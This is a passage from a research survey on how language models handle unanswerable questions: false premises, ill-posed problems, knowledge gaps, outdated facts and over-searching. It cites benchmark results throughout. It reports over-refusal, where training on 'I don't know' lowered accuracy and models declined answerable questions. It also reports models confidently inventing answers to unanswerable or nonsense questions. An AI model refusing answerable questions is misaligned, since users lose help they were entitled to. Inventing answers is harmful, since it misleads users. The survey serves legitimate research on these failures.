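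Two other datasets from the same period take their questions from different sources. FalseQA (2023) contains 2,365 questions that people deliberately wrote with false premises, such as how many eyes the sun has, each with an explanation and a corrected question. Many of these premises are plainly absurd, whereas a false premise in a Reddit question is usually an honest mistake. (QA)² (2022) uses real search queries, some with questionable assumptions and some without. Questionable assumptions include both false and unverifiable ones, so a model's failure on the dataset may come from either kind.

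### Ill-posed problems

A request to find "the value" of something presupposes that exactly one value fits the conditions. In an ill-posed problem, either several values fit or none does. For example, the conditions contradict each other if a rectangle is said to have sides of 3 and 5 and an area of 20, and there are too few of them if the only measurement given is a side of 3. A reader can detect either fault without looking anything up, so math problems are a convenient way to test whether a model will challenge a question.

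Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, give an example with an invented operation, a ⊗ b = a²/b. The task is to find

[(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)],

which comes to 1/12 − 3/4, or −2/3. If the problem omits the definition of ⊗, the value could be almost anything. One of the models assumed that ⊗ meant addition and confidently answered 0.

They tested five open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, on 1,000 problems from SUM, a set of competition problems that its makers edited to be unanswerable. They instructed the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem could not be solved.

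| Model | Abstained correctly | Invented an answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17.9% | 29.3% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.4% | 23.5% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.0% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2% | 18.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.5% | 17.0% | 30.6% |

The last column covers responses that were still going after 10,000 tokens or that consisted of word fragments. Many of these repeatedly noted that the operation was undefined and then tried another interpretation.

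Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models had detected the fault before failing to abstain. They interrupted the reasoning at various points and made the model answer at once. Depending on the model, it now correctly abstained on 53% to 85% of the problems where it had originally reached no conclusion, and on 19% to 47% of those where it had invented an answer.

These figures appear to count a problem if the model abstained at any of the interruptions. Across all the interruptions, the same models replied "I don't know" only 6% to 37% of the time in the failed cases, compared with 70% to 87% when they eventually abstained. In the failed cases, then, the models recognized only intermittently that they couldn't answer. When asked at the same points to explain why the problem was unanswerable, they explained correctly for at least 81% of problems, but they could already tell from the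 request that it had no answer.

Probes trained on the activations to separate answerable from unanswerable problems grew more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80% by the end. The activations thus contained information about solvability that the final answers often did not reflect. It is uncertain how general that information is, because the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset. They may have partly learned the traces left by the editing, as classifiers do on other sets of artificially unanswerable questions.

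The best evidence that the information is useful comes from an intervention by Liu and colleagues. They ran a probe during the reasoning and, when it signalled an unanswerable problem, inserted an instruction not to guess and ended the reasoning. On SUM's test set, this raised correct abstention by R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. For Qwen3-14B, abstention rose from 54.2% to 78.2% and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

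Ending the reasoning early without the instruction raised the Llama model's abstention rate to only 26.1% and made it invent answers more often than before. With the full method, the model abstained on 60.9% of the unanswerable problems but gave the right reason on 53.2%, so some users would get "I don't know" without learning which condition was missing.

A system can also use the doubts that a model writes down. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning about sound problems with reasoning about versions that lacked some information. They collected 102 expressions typical of the second kind, such as "impossible to determine". One of their methods measures how densely these appear in the first ℓ tokens of a response T:

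u(T, ℓ) = (number of such expressions in the first ℓ tokens) / ℓ

The operator runs the model on n sound problems and records the highest density each response reaches. If the operator will accept stopping too early on a share α of sound problems, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these values, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 problems and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest value. The system stops any later response that exceeds it, and can then abstain or ask for the missing information. If the new sound problems resemble the original 99, the system will wrongly stop at most 5% of them on average. The guarantee does not cover how many ill-posed problems the system will catch, which depends on how often the model expresses doubt.

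Setting the threshold for this method requires no examples of ill-posed problems from the new subject. This is useful because users can omit or confuse things in so many ways that a representative collection would be hard to assemble. The method also works on commercial models whose activations are inaccessible, as long as their reasoning is visible.

### False premises and models of 2026

BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests models on nonsense questions that sound professional. One question asks how much of the variation in how often a team releases software is due to its indentation style and how much to the length of its variable names. In his AI Engineer talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), Gostev shows a Claude Sonnet model replying that nobody can meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model makes a similar objection, but then calls both factors strong indicators of engineering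 culture and continues with the analysis.

The second version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response as a clear challenge, a partial challenge or an acceptance of the nonsense. The page on Arena, the model-ranking company where Gostev works, gives these rates of clear challenge:

| Model | Clearly challenged the question |
|---|---|
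| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent beta | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Newer models have replaced several of these models, but the results show that a generally capable model may still accept a bad premise. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored far below the smaller Qwen 3.5.

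More reasoning did not reliably raise the score, and for several model families it lowered it. Gostev read many of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces and told the AI Engineer audience that they often contained one line questioning the premise, followed by 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller models. Gostev guesses that developers have rewarded models heavily for solving tasks and seldom for recognising that a task should not be solved.

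One reason for caution about the scores is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came first, was also one of the three judges, although the other two came from OpenAI and Google. An independent critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the benchmark rewards a blunt style of reply as well as the ability to detect nonsense. A model that spots the problem, mentions it and then tries to be useful gets only partial credit. Since all 100 questions are nonsense, a model that challenged every question it received would score 100%. CREPE avoids this by including sound questions.

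In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these rates are not comparable with those in its earlier cards. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes a false-premises test. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do not list a separate one among their honesty tests.

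## Answerable questions outside the model's knowledge or training domain

Whether a sound question with a known answer is out-of-knowledge depends on the model. You can't tell this from the question's wording or the facts, so the label is meaningless without a named model.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, separates gaps in a particular model's knowledge from things that no human knows. If a model doesn't know the date of Marie Curie's thesis defence, a better model could supply it. Questions about known unknowns, such as what Socrates ate on his tenth birthday, are beyond any model.

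### How the label changes between models

Two similarly capable models can have quite different gaps in their knowledge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compares two 12-billion-parameter models that have the same design but were trained on different text. On the TriviaQA test set, one model correctly answered 650 questions that the other got wrong, and the other correctly answered 826 that the first got wrong. Each of these 1,476 questions was out-of-knowledge for only one of the two models.

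Models from different companies also differ in which questions they answer correctly. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model of similar size. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Labels marking which factual questions one model should decline would therefore be wrong for another on about one question in five. *KARL* (2026) points out that developers who train a model to abstain have to test it extensively to produce such labels, and cannot simply reuse them for another model.

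Labels recording which questions a model can answer can go out of date with further training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trained Llama 3 8B on questions that it already answered correctly and with high certainty, so the training should have added little new knowledge. They retested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Among questions where the model had given the right option a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. Not all of these rises would have been large enough to change the label, but some questions marked "I don't know" at the start of training may be answerable by the end.

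A common training method replaces every answer that the original model got wrong with "I don't know". After training of this kind, accuracy fell from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Natural Questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to two causes. The replacements stay fixed while the model changes, and very similar questions can receive opposite labels, which makes it hard for the model to learn which ones to decline.

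### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

The label can also depend on the question's phrasing. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as outside a model's knowledge only if the model fails under every phrasing of the question. K(q,m), the condition that model m would answer question q correctly, can fail for one phrasing and hold for another, so this standard is stricter than a single failure of K.

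*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) studies facts that a model has stored but can't always retrieve. In one of its examples, a model may correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight responses to each prompt. If g(q) is the share of correct responses among those that could be marked right or wrong, then

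a model encodes a fact ⇔ g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt that includes the original text leading up to the fact

a model knows a fact ⇔ g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions about the fact, two in each direction.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning reduced these failures to 11% or 12%. The same question can therefore be outside GPT-5's knowledge with reasoning off and within it with reasoning on, so the m in K(q,m) has to include the model's settings.

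Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

These results show that a wrong answer, or an "I don't know", is weak evidence that the model never learned the fact. They don't show that leading models have stored nearly everything, because Wikipedia tends to cover relatively prominent facts and developers are likely to include it in training. The encoding test also gives the model about 100 words of the original article, which may help it guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that they considered hard to guess.

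### Unfamiliar domains

A model can also fail when it has the facts it needs. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier language model, on SQuAD 1.1 to pick answers out of Wikipedia paragraphs. They then tested it on five other datasets whose questions also came with passages meant to contain the answers. These questions and passages were out-of-domain, meaning they differed in kind from those in training.

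| Test dataset | Kind of material | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs | 81% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with text from the web | 48% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts from Wikipedia | 45% |
| Natural Questions | Google searches with Wikipedia text | 43% |
| NewsQA | Questions about long news articles | 40% |
| SearchQA | Quiz-show clues with snippets from web searches | 18% |

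Adding 2,000 SearchQA examples to the training data raised the SearchQA score from 18% to 60%. The test passages were the same, so most of the improvement must have come from training on this kind of material rather than from access to more of the needed facts.

Kamath and colleagues distinguish detecting unfamiliar questions from predicting errors, because a system can answer unfamiliar questions correctly. On four of the five new datasets, abstaining on everything unfamiliar would discard correct answers to 40% to 48% of the questions.

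Answer-confidence didn't predict errors equally well across domains. When it was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% on the other datasets. The low figure for SQuAD confidence had a technical cause: training accepted one answer per question, while the test accepted several. With only one accepted answer, the model's confidence on SQuAD matched its accuracy, but it remained overconfident on the unfamiliar datasets. (The scores were also poor at identifying unanswerable questions.)

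If an operator sets the threshold at 0.6, the system will answer borderline questions of both kinds, but it will get about one in five of the familiar ones and more than half of the unfamiliar ones wrong.

Large language models train on a much wider range of text than BERT did on SQuAD, so it is harder to say what is out-of-domain for them. Their knowledge still varies by subject. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions from six fields, without documents or tools. Each model's score was its correct answers minus its wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. These rankings are out of date now that newer models have appeared, but the differences between fields show why a single overall knowledge score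 can mislead someone who wants to use the model in one field.

### How researchers measure what a model knows

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a single answer can be right or wrong by chance. Kadavath and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they recorded the model's chance of answering correctly as 20/30, or 67%.

Converting that share into a yes or no requires a cut-off. Kadavath and colleagues usually counted a question as known if more than half the samples were right, but they sometimes used a quarter for difficult mathematical problems because so few of those problems passed the higher cut-off. Guessing can also inflate the share. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked whole numbers in that range at random.

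Marking sampled answers requires an answer key, which a system in use does not have. Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained models to estimate the share of their answers that would be correct. They call this estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know". An additional output on the model computes P(IK) from the question before the model proposes any answer. If a model had answered a training question correctly 20 times and incorrectly 10 times, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

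On new TriviaQA questions, the P(IK) of a 52-billion-parameter model separated known from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.86, and the percentages closely matched how often the model was right. P(IK) also responded to supplied text, although the training had used questions without articles. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% if an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. P(IK) therefore estimates whether the model can answer using both its memory and any text it is given.

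A successful estimate might reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this using questions that only one of the two 12-billion-parameter models answered correctly.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46% | 41% |
| B's average P(IK) | 41% | 48% |

Each model's estimates were only about 6 percentage points higher for the questions it could answer. P(IK) had probably learned mostly how difficult questions are in general.

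Later studies disagreed about whether models have any special information about their own knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a Qwen and a Llama model learned to predict whether answers to MMLU questions were correct. Each model predicted whether the other's answers were correct about as well as the other did.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that such results arose because models tend to succeed on the same questions. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from those of another model reading the same question. Across all questions, the other model's activations were usually just as useful. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but gave no advantage in mathematics. This is modest evidence that models carry information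 about their own factual gaps, and all the probes were much less accurate on the questions where the models differed.

### Whether models decline the right questions

A model might have useful information about its gaps and still decline the wrong questions. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested 16 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Counting refusals would not have been enough, because a model can decline more often without getting better at choosing which questions to decline. They introduced the Refusal Index, a rank correlation:

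Refusal Index = Corr(rank of rᵢ, rank of wᵢ),

where rᵢ is the model's probability of declining question i, and wᵢ is its probability of getting that question wrong if it has to answer. A model that is always more likely to decline harder questions scores 1, and one that declines at random scores 0.

A single response doesn't reveal either probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes. In the first pass the model may decline, and in the second it has to answer the questions it declined. This sorts the questions into four groups, according to whether the model declined and whether its answer was wrong. Pan and colleagues then assume that two hidden, normally distributed scores produced these outcomes, one for declining and one for being wrong. They find the correlation ρ between the scores that best fits the four counts and convert it:

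Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

For example, suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if forced to answer all 100. If it would get 25 of the declined questions wrong, the index is 0, because random refusals would do as well. If it would get 30 of them wrong, the index is about 0.30, and at 40 it is about 0.80.

The table gives results for seven of the models, all of which now have newer successors.

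| Model | Answered correctly | Declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

Even the best models were far from a perfect ranking. Instructions to be more cautious made models decline more often but changed the index relatively little. Accuracy accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the index. The company that made a model predicted its score better than the model's size did. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy would suggest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. Pan and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but with only two to four models from each family, they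 could not identify which differences mattered.

The index suits out-of-knowledge questions, but not questions with no right answer, because it relies on forced answers that can be right. To test models on passages that lacked the answer or contradicted one another, Pan and colleagues therefore had to mix these items equally with ordinary factual questions. The average index for five models was 0.48 on the factual questions alone, 0.32 when half the items had passages without the answer, and 0.24 when half had contradictory passages.

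A model can also rank questions well and still make many errors because it answers too many of them. Jackson and colleagues measured this tendency with a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. They told the models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its responses were wrong. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so about 22% of its responses were wrong, less than half of GPT-5's share.

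### Wrong answers that resemble knowledge

Some errors are much harder to detect than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides errors by whether the model relied on a learned association with the subject.

An unassociated error occurs when the model has no strong link between the subject and the answer it gives. A model that has learned almost nothing about a Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland only because Portland is a city. In an associated error, the model has learned a strong link but draws the wrong conclusion from it. It may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, although he was born in Honolulu.

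Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 statements about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name, which largely prevented information about the person from reaching the point where the model produced its answer. They classed the error as associated if blocking changed the probabilities of the possible answers more than it did on average for correct answers, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones.

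They next tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the model's attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
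| Answer-confidence | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral gave similar results. For both models, answer-confidence was no better than guessing at detecting associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is using what it has learned about the subject. It does this both when it recalls a fact correctly and when it follows a misleading association. Training the models to decline questions that lead to associated errors also worked poorly.

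Repeated sampling has the same weakness without an answer key. If a model answers "Chicago" in all 30 samples, a researcher with the key can mark every answer wrong and label the question out-of-knowledge. A deployed system has no key, so it can detect only that the answers agree.

Cheang and colleagues also sorted Llama's answers by the person's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views.

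| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Llama made far fewer errors about popular people, but about 29% of those errors were associated, compared with about 1% of errors about the least popular group. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector that performs well on obscure ones will miss more errors than its test score suggests.

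The proportions may differ in larger models. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the share of facts that Gemma 3 models had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A model that has stored more about obscure people may make fewer unassociated errors about them, but Cheang and colleagues did not test larger models or ones that reason before answering.

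## Borderline questions and the response each reason calls for

A question can fail more than one condition at once. Suppose a user supplies the passage about Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes and asks when she defended her thesis. The passage doesn't give the date. If the model doesn't have the date in memory either, S and K both fail.

The table lists the possible combinations of the three conditions. K here means the model would answer correctly from memory, without the passage.

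| S: passage supports an answer | T: presuppositions are true | K: model is right from memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | When did Curie win the Chemistry prize? |
| Yes | Yes | No | When did she defend her thesis? (The passage gives the date, but the model lacks it.) |
| No | Yes | Yes | Where was she born? (The model knows.) |
| No | Yes | No | When did she defend her thesis? (Neither has the date.) |
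| Yes | No | No | When did she win the Peace Prize? (The passage wrongly reports one.) |
| No | No | No | When did she win the Peace Prize? (The passage lists only her real prizes.) |

The two missing combinations would pair a false presupposition with a correct answer from memory, which is impossible because a question with a false presupposition has no correct direct answer. K therefore fails for every false-premise question, even if the model has stored the fact that Curie never won the Peace Prize. To correct the user from memory, the model has to be able to answer the separate question of whether she won it at all. If it can't, the question involves both a false premise and a gap in the model's knowledge.

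Fixing one problem may therefore leave another. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) has a separate category for questions that are both ambiguous and beyond the model's knowledge. The paper's method is to clarify a question and sample the model's answers again. If the uncertainty drops sharply, ambiguity was probably the main cause.

### Passages that are silent, wrong or out of date

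When the passage omits Curie's birthplace but the model knows it, S clearly fails and K holds, but researchers disagree about how the model should reply. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) takes the strict view that a system working from a supplied text should answer only if the text contains enough evidence. Joren and colleagues prefer a model that answers correctly whenever it can and otherwise abstains. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes tests in which models had to judge claims with the evidence withheld. The researchers did not treat a verdict in these tests as a clear error, because the model might have been right from memory.

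A factually wrong passage is harder to classify. The page that wrongly gives Kraków as Curie's birthplace satisfies S, and if the model has the correct answer, Warsaw, in memory, T and K hold too. All three conditions can therefore hold even when following the passage would produce a wrong answer. A system that may use both the passage and its memory should report the conflict or check a third source.

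Correct text can also become outdated. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its 696 districts. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) gave models passages from before and after the reform, each correct at its date. Small models that did not know about the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with 0% to 5% for five models that knew about it. Those five also differed from the small models in size or developer, so knowledge of the reform may not explain the whole gap.

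### Facts that change after training

The reform also shows that K and T depend on the date. Bình Dương province is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, so a model that correctly placed an address in the province in early 2025 would be wrong to give the same answer today. A question about who currently heads one of the abolished district governments was sound before the reform but now has a false presupposition.

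Newer models may have learned about a change but not use that information in their answers. Phan and Nguyen found that at least 20 of 67 models had learned about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the reform. On plain questions, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this rate to as much as 100%.

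For those 14 models, K usually fails on the plain question even though the model has stored the fact. The label "out-of-knowledge" is technically correct, but it could prompt a search for a document when adding a date to the question may be enough. The position of the date also matters. In a further test on 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

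If the change came after a model's training data ended, the model lacks the fact. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models working from memory judged claims about such changes correctly only 46% to 58% of the time. Models need a current source to judge these claims, though the paper also examines cases in which they retrieve the evidence and fail to use it.

### Invented countries and obscure real ones

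Suppose one user asks for the capital of Palau and another for the capital of Tessaronia, an invented country. Palau's capital is Ngerulmud, so the first question has an answer, though it may be out-of-knowledge for a particular model. The second falsely presupposes that Tessaronia exists. A model with no stored information about either name has little basis for telling the two cases apart.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names from pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on these invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real concepts, but only 0.322 with those on common ones.

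The models also accepted invented concepts more readily when the question took their existence for granted. Six open models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's corresponding rates for invented terms were 2.8% and 35.0%.

Researchers disagree about how to classify these questions. *HalluLens* (2025) puts invented names under knowledge beyond the model's training data. This grouping makes sense for predicting behavior, since models treat invented and obscure names alike. But under T, the Tessaronia question has a false premise, and no further training could supply the country's capital.

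Proving that something doesn't exist is also hard. Jung and Gonen counted a concept as invented if it never appeared in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens, and they acknowledge that some of these concepts may exist. As with Minecraft's copper horse armor, a model that cannot check should say only that it has no information about Tessaronia. The same reply would be honest for Palau if the model knew nothing about it.

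### Known unknowns and missing details

Known unknowns, such as what Socrates ate on his tenth birthday, fail both S and K, but a better passage or model won't help. They are best treated as a separate category, and the model should reply that nobody knows.

Whether a question has an unknown answer or a false premise can depend on its wording. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, label a request for the latest coordinates of Atlantis "answer unknown". But the request presupposes that Atlantis exists and that someone has located it, so "false premise" fits at least as well. They label "Where is the star of bethlehem located?" a false premise, although their reference answer is that the location is unclear. Their example of an unknown answer, "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", presupposes that the tournament has already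 happened.

Other questions lack a detail that only the user can supply. The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. The wording does not determine one answer, so the question is ill-posed and T fails in the broad sense that includes uniqueness. Yet the user probably has one Georgia in mind and holds no false belief to correct. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, therefore treat underspecification as a separate source of uncertainty. Even a model with complete factual knowledge would have to find out what the user meant.

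Users would find it tiresome if a model asked about every ambiguity. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, are ambiguous. One example is the release date of the first Harry Potter film, which depends on the country. They also note that the user may not have the missing detail. When there are few possibilities, a short answer covering all of them may be more useful than a clarifying question.

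### Matching the reply to the reason

| What is wrong | Suitable reply | Unsuitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The passage lacks the answer | Say that the text does not tell, or search further if allowed | Ask the user to rephrase |
| The question has a false premise | Correct the premise | Look for an answer to the original question |
| A detail is missing that the user has | Ask for it, or offer the possibilities | Choose one without saying so |
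| The model lacks the answer | Consult a source, or defer to someone who knows | Blame the question |
| Nobody knows | Say that nobody knows | Keep searching |

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for AI systems that carry out tasks, applies the third row to actions. If it is unclear which patient or flight an instruction concerns, the system should ask or present the candidates before it acts, and a warning afterwards does not count.

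Models often give the wrong kind of reply. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) describes models that asked for a clearer question when they needed more documents. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when simply given the question.

When a question has more than one problem, the order in which the system handles them matters. Suppose someone asks when the capital of Georgia hosted the Olympics. Atlanta, the capital of the US state, hosted them in 1996, but Tbilisi, the capital of the country, never has. The system should therefore ask which Georgia the user means before judging whether the premise is false, or else explain both cases.

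### What unnecessary searching costs

A search can supply missing text or a fact that the model lacks, but it can't make a false premise true, such as that Curie won a Peace Prize, or reveal which Georgia a user means. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool to measure what happens when models search anyway. Their dataset, OverSearchQA, has 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones of similar topic and length.

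On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points) but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). The paper's figures of a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss are relative to the starting rates.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention on false premises fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The last two columns below show averages for the other eight models.

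| Unanswerable questions | All nine, no search | All nine, search | Other eight, no search | Other eight, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Underspecified | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

Search lowered those eight models' scores by about four points on false-premise and underspecified questions, but did not lower them on questions with unknown answers.

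Search can lead a model to give a specific answer when it shouldn't. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama 3.2 3B first asked which shooting the user meant. With search, it found a 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Ohio and named the band on stage. Kimi-K2 first explained that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

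The retrieved documents help explain this. Xie and colleagues used a language model to label whether each document contained evidence that the question was flawed or unanswerable. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any. Models abstained correctly 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents contained such evidence, but only 16% to 20% of the time when none did. The questions in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the documents may not account for the whole difference.

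Searching also doubled the average resources used per correct response, from the equivalent of 382 generated tokens to 765, counting generated text, retrieved text and search calls. As the researchers let o4-mini make more searches, up to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its rate of correct abstention kept declining.

Giving six models examples of good abstention raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%. But the examples gave the same final answer, "I don't know", for the president in 2050, the capital of the moon and the weather in an unnamed place. The second question calls for saying that the moon has no capital, and the third for asking which place is meant. The scoring accepts "I don't know" for all three, so it doesn't measure the harm of giving the wrong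 kind of abstention.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data and remains however much a model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can shrink with more data. One common method considers a range of models that could fit the data and splits their total uncertainty:

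H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x).

Here x is the question, y the answer and θ one of the candidate models. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, which counts as aleatoric. The second is the disagreement between models, which counts as epistemic.

Suppose two candidate models are equally plausible. If one assigns probability 1 to Warsaw as Curie's birthplace and the other assigns probability 1 to Kraków, all the uncertainty is epistemic. If both assign probability 0.5 to each city, it is all aleatoric. If both assign probability 1 to 1911 as the year she won the Peace Prize, both kinds of uncertainty are zero, even though she never won it. The formula measures how the answers are spread, so it cannot detect a false premise shared by all the models.

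Uncertainty from missing text or details can count as either aleatoric (irreducible) or epistemic (reducible). Kirchhof and colleagues consider a chatbot partway through a conversation. Its uncertainty is aleatoric if it has only the words so far, but the same uncertainty is epistemic if it can ask a question or search for a document. They draw on earlier engineering work which concluded that whoever builds the model chooses the label. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also cites this dependence on the modeler as a reason to look beyond the two categories.

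Out-of-knowledge questions fit the epistemic category best, though definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even there. In the Warsaw and Kraków example, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models not yet ruled out, because only two remain.

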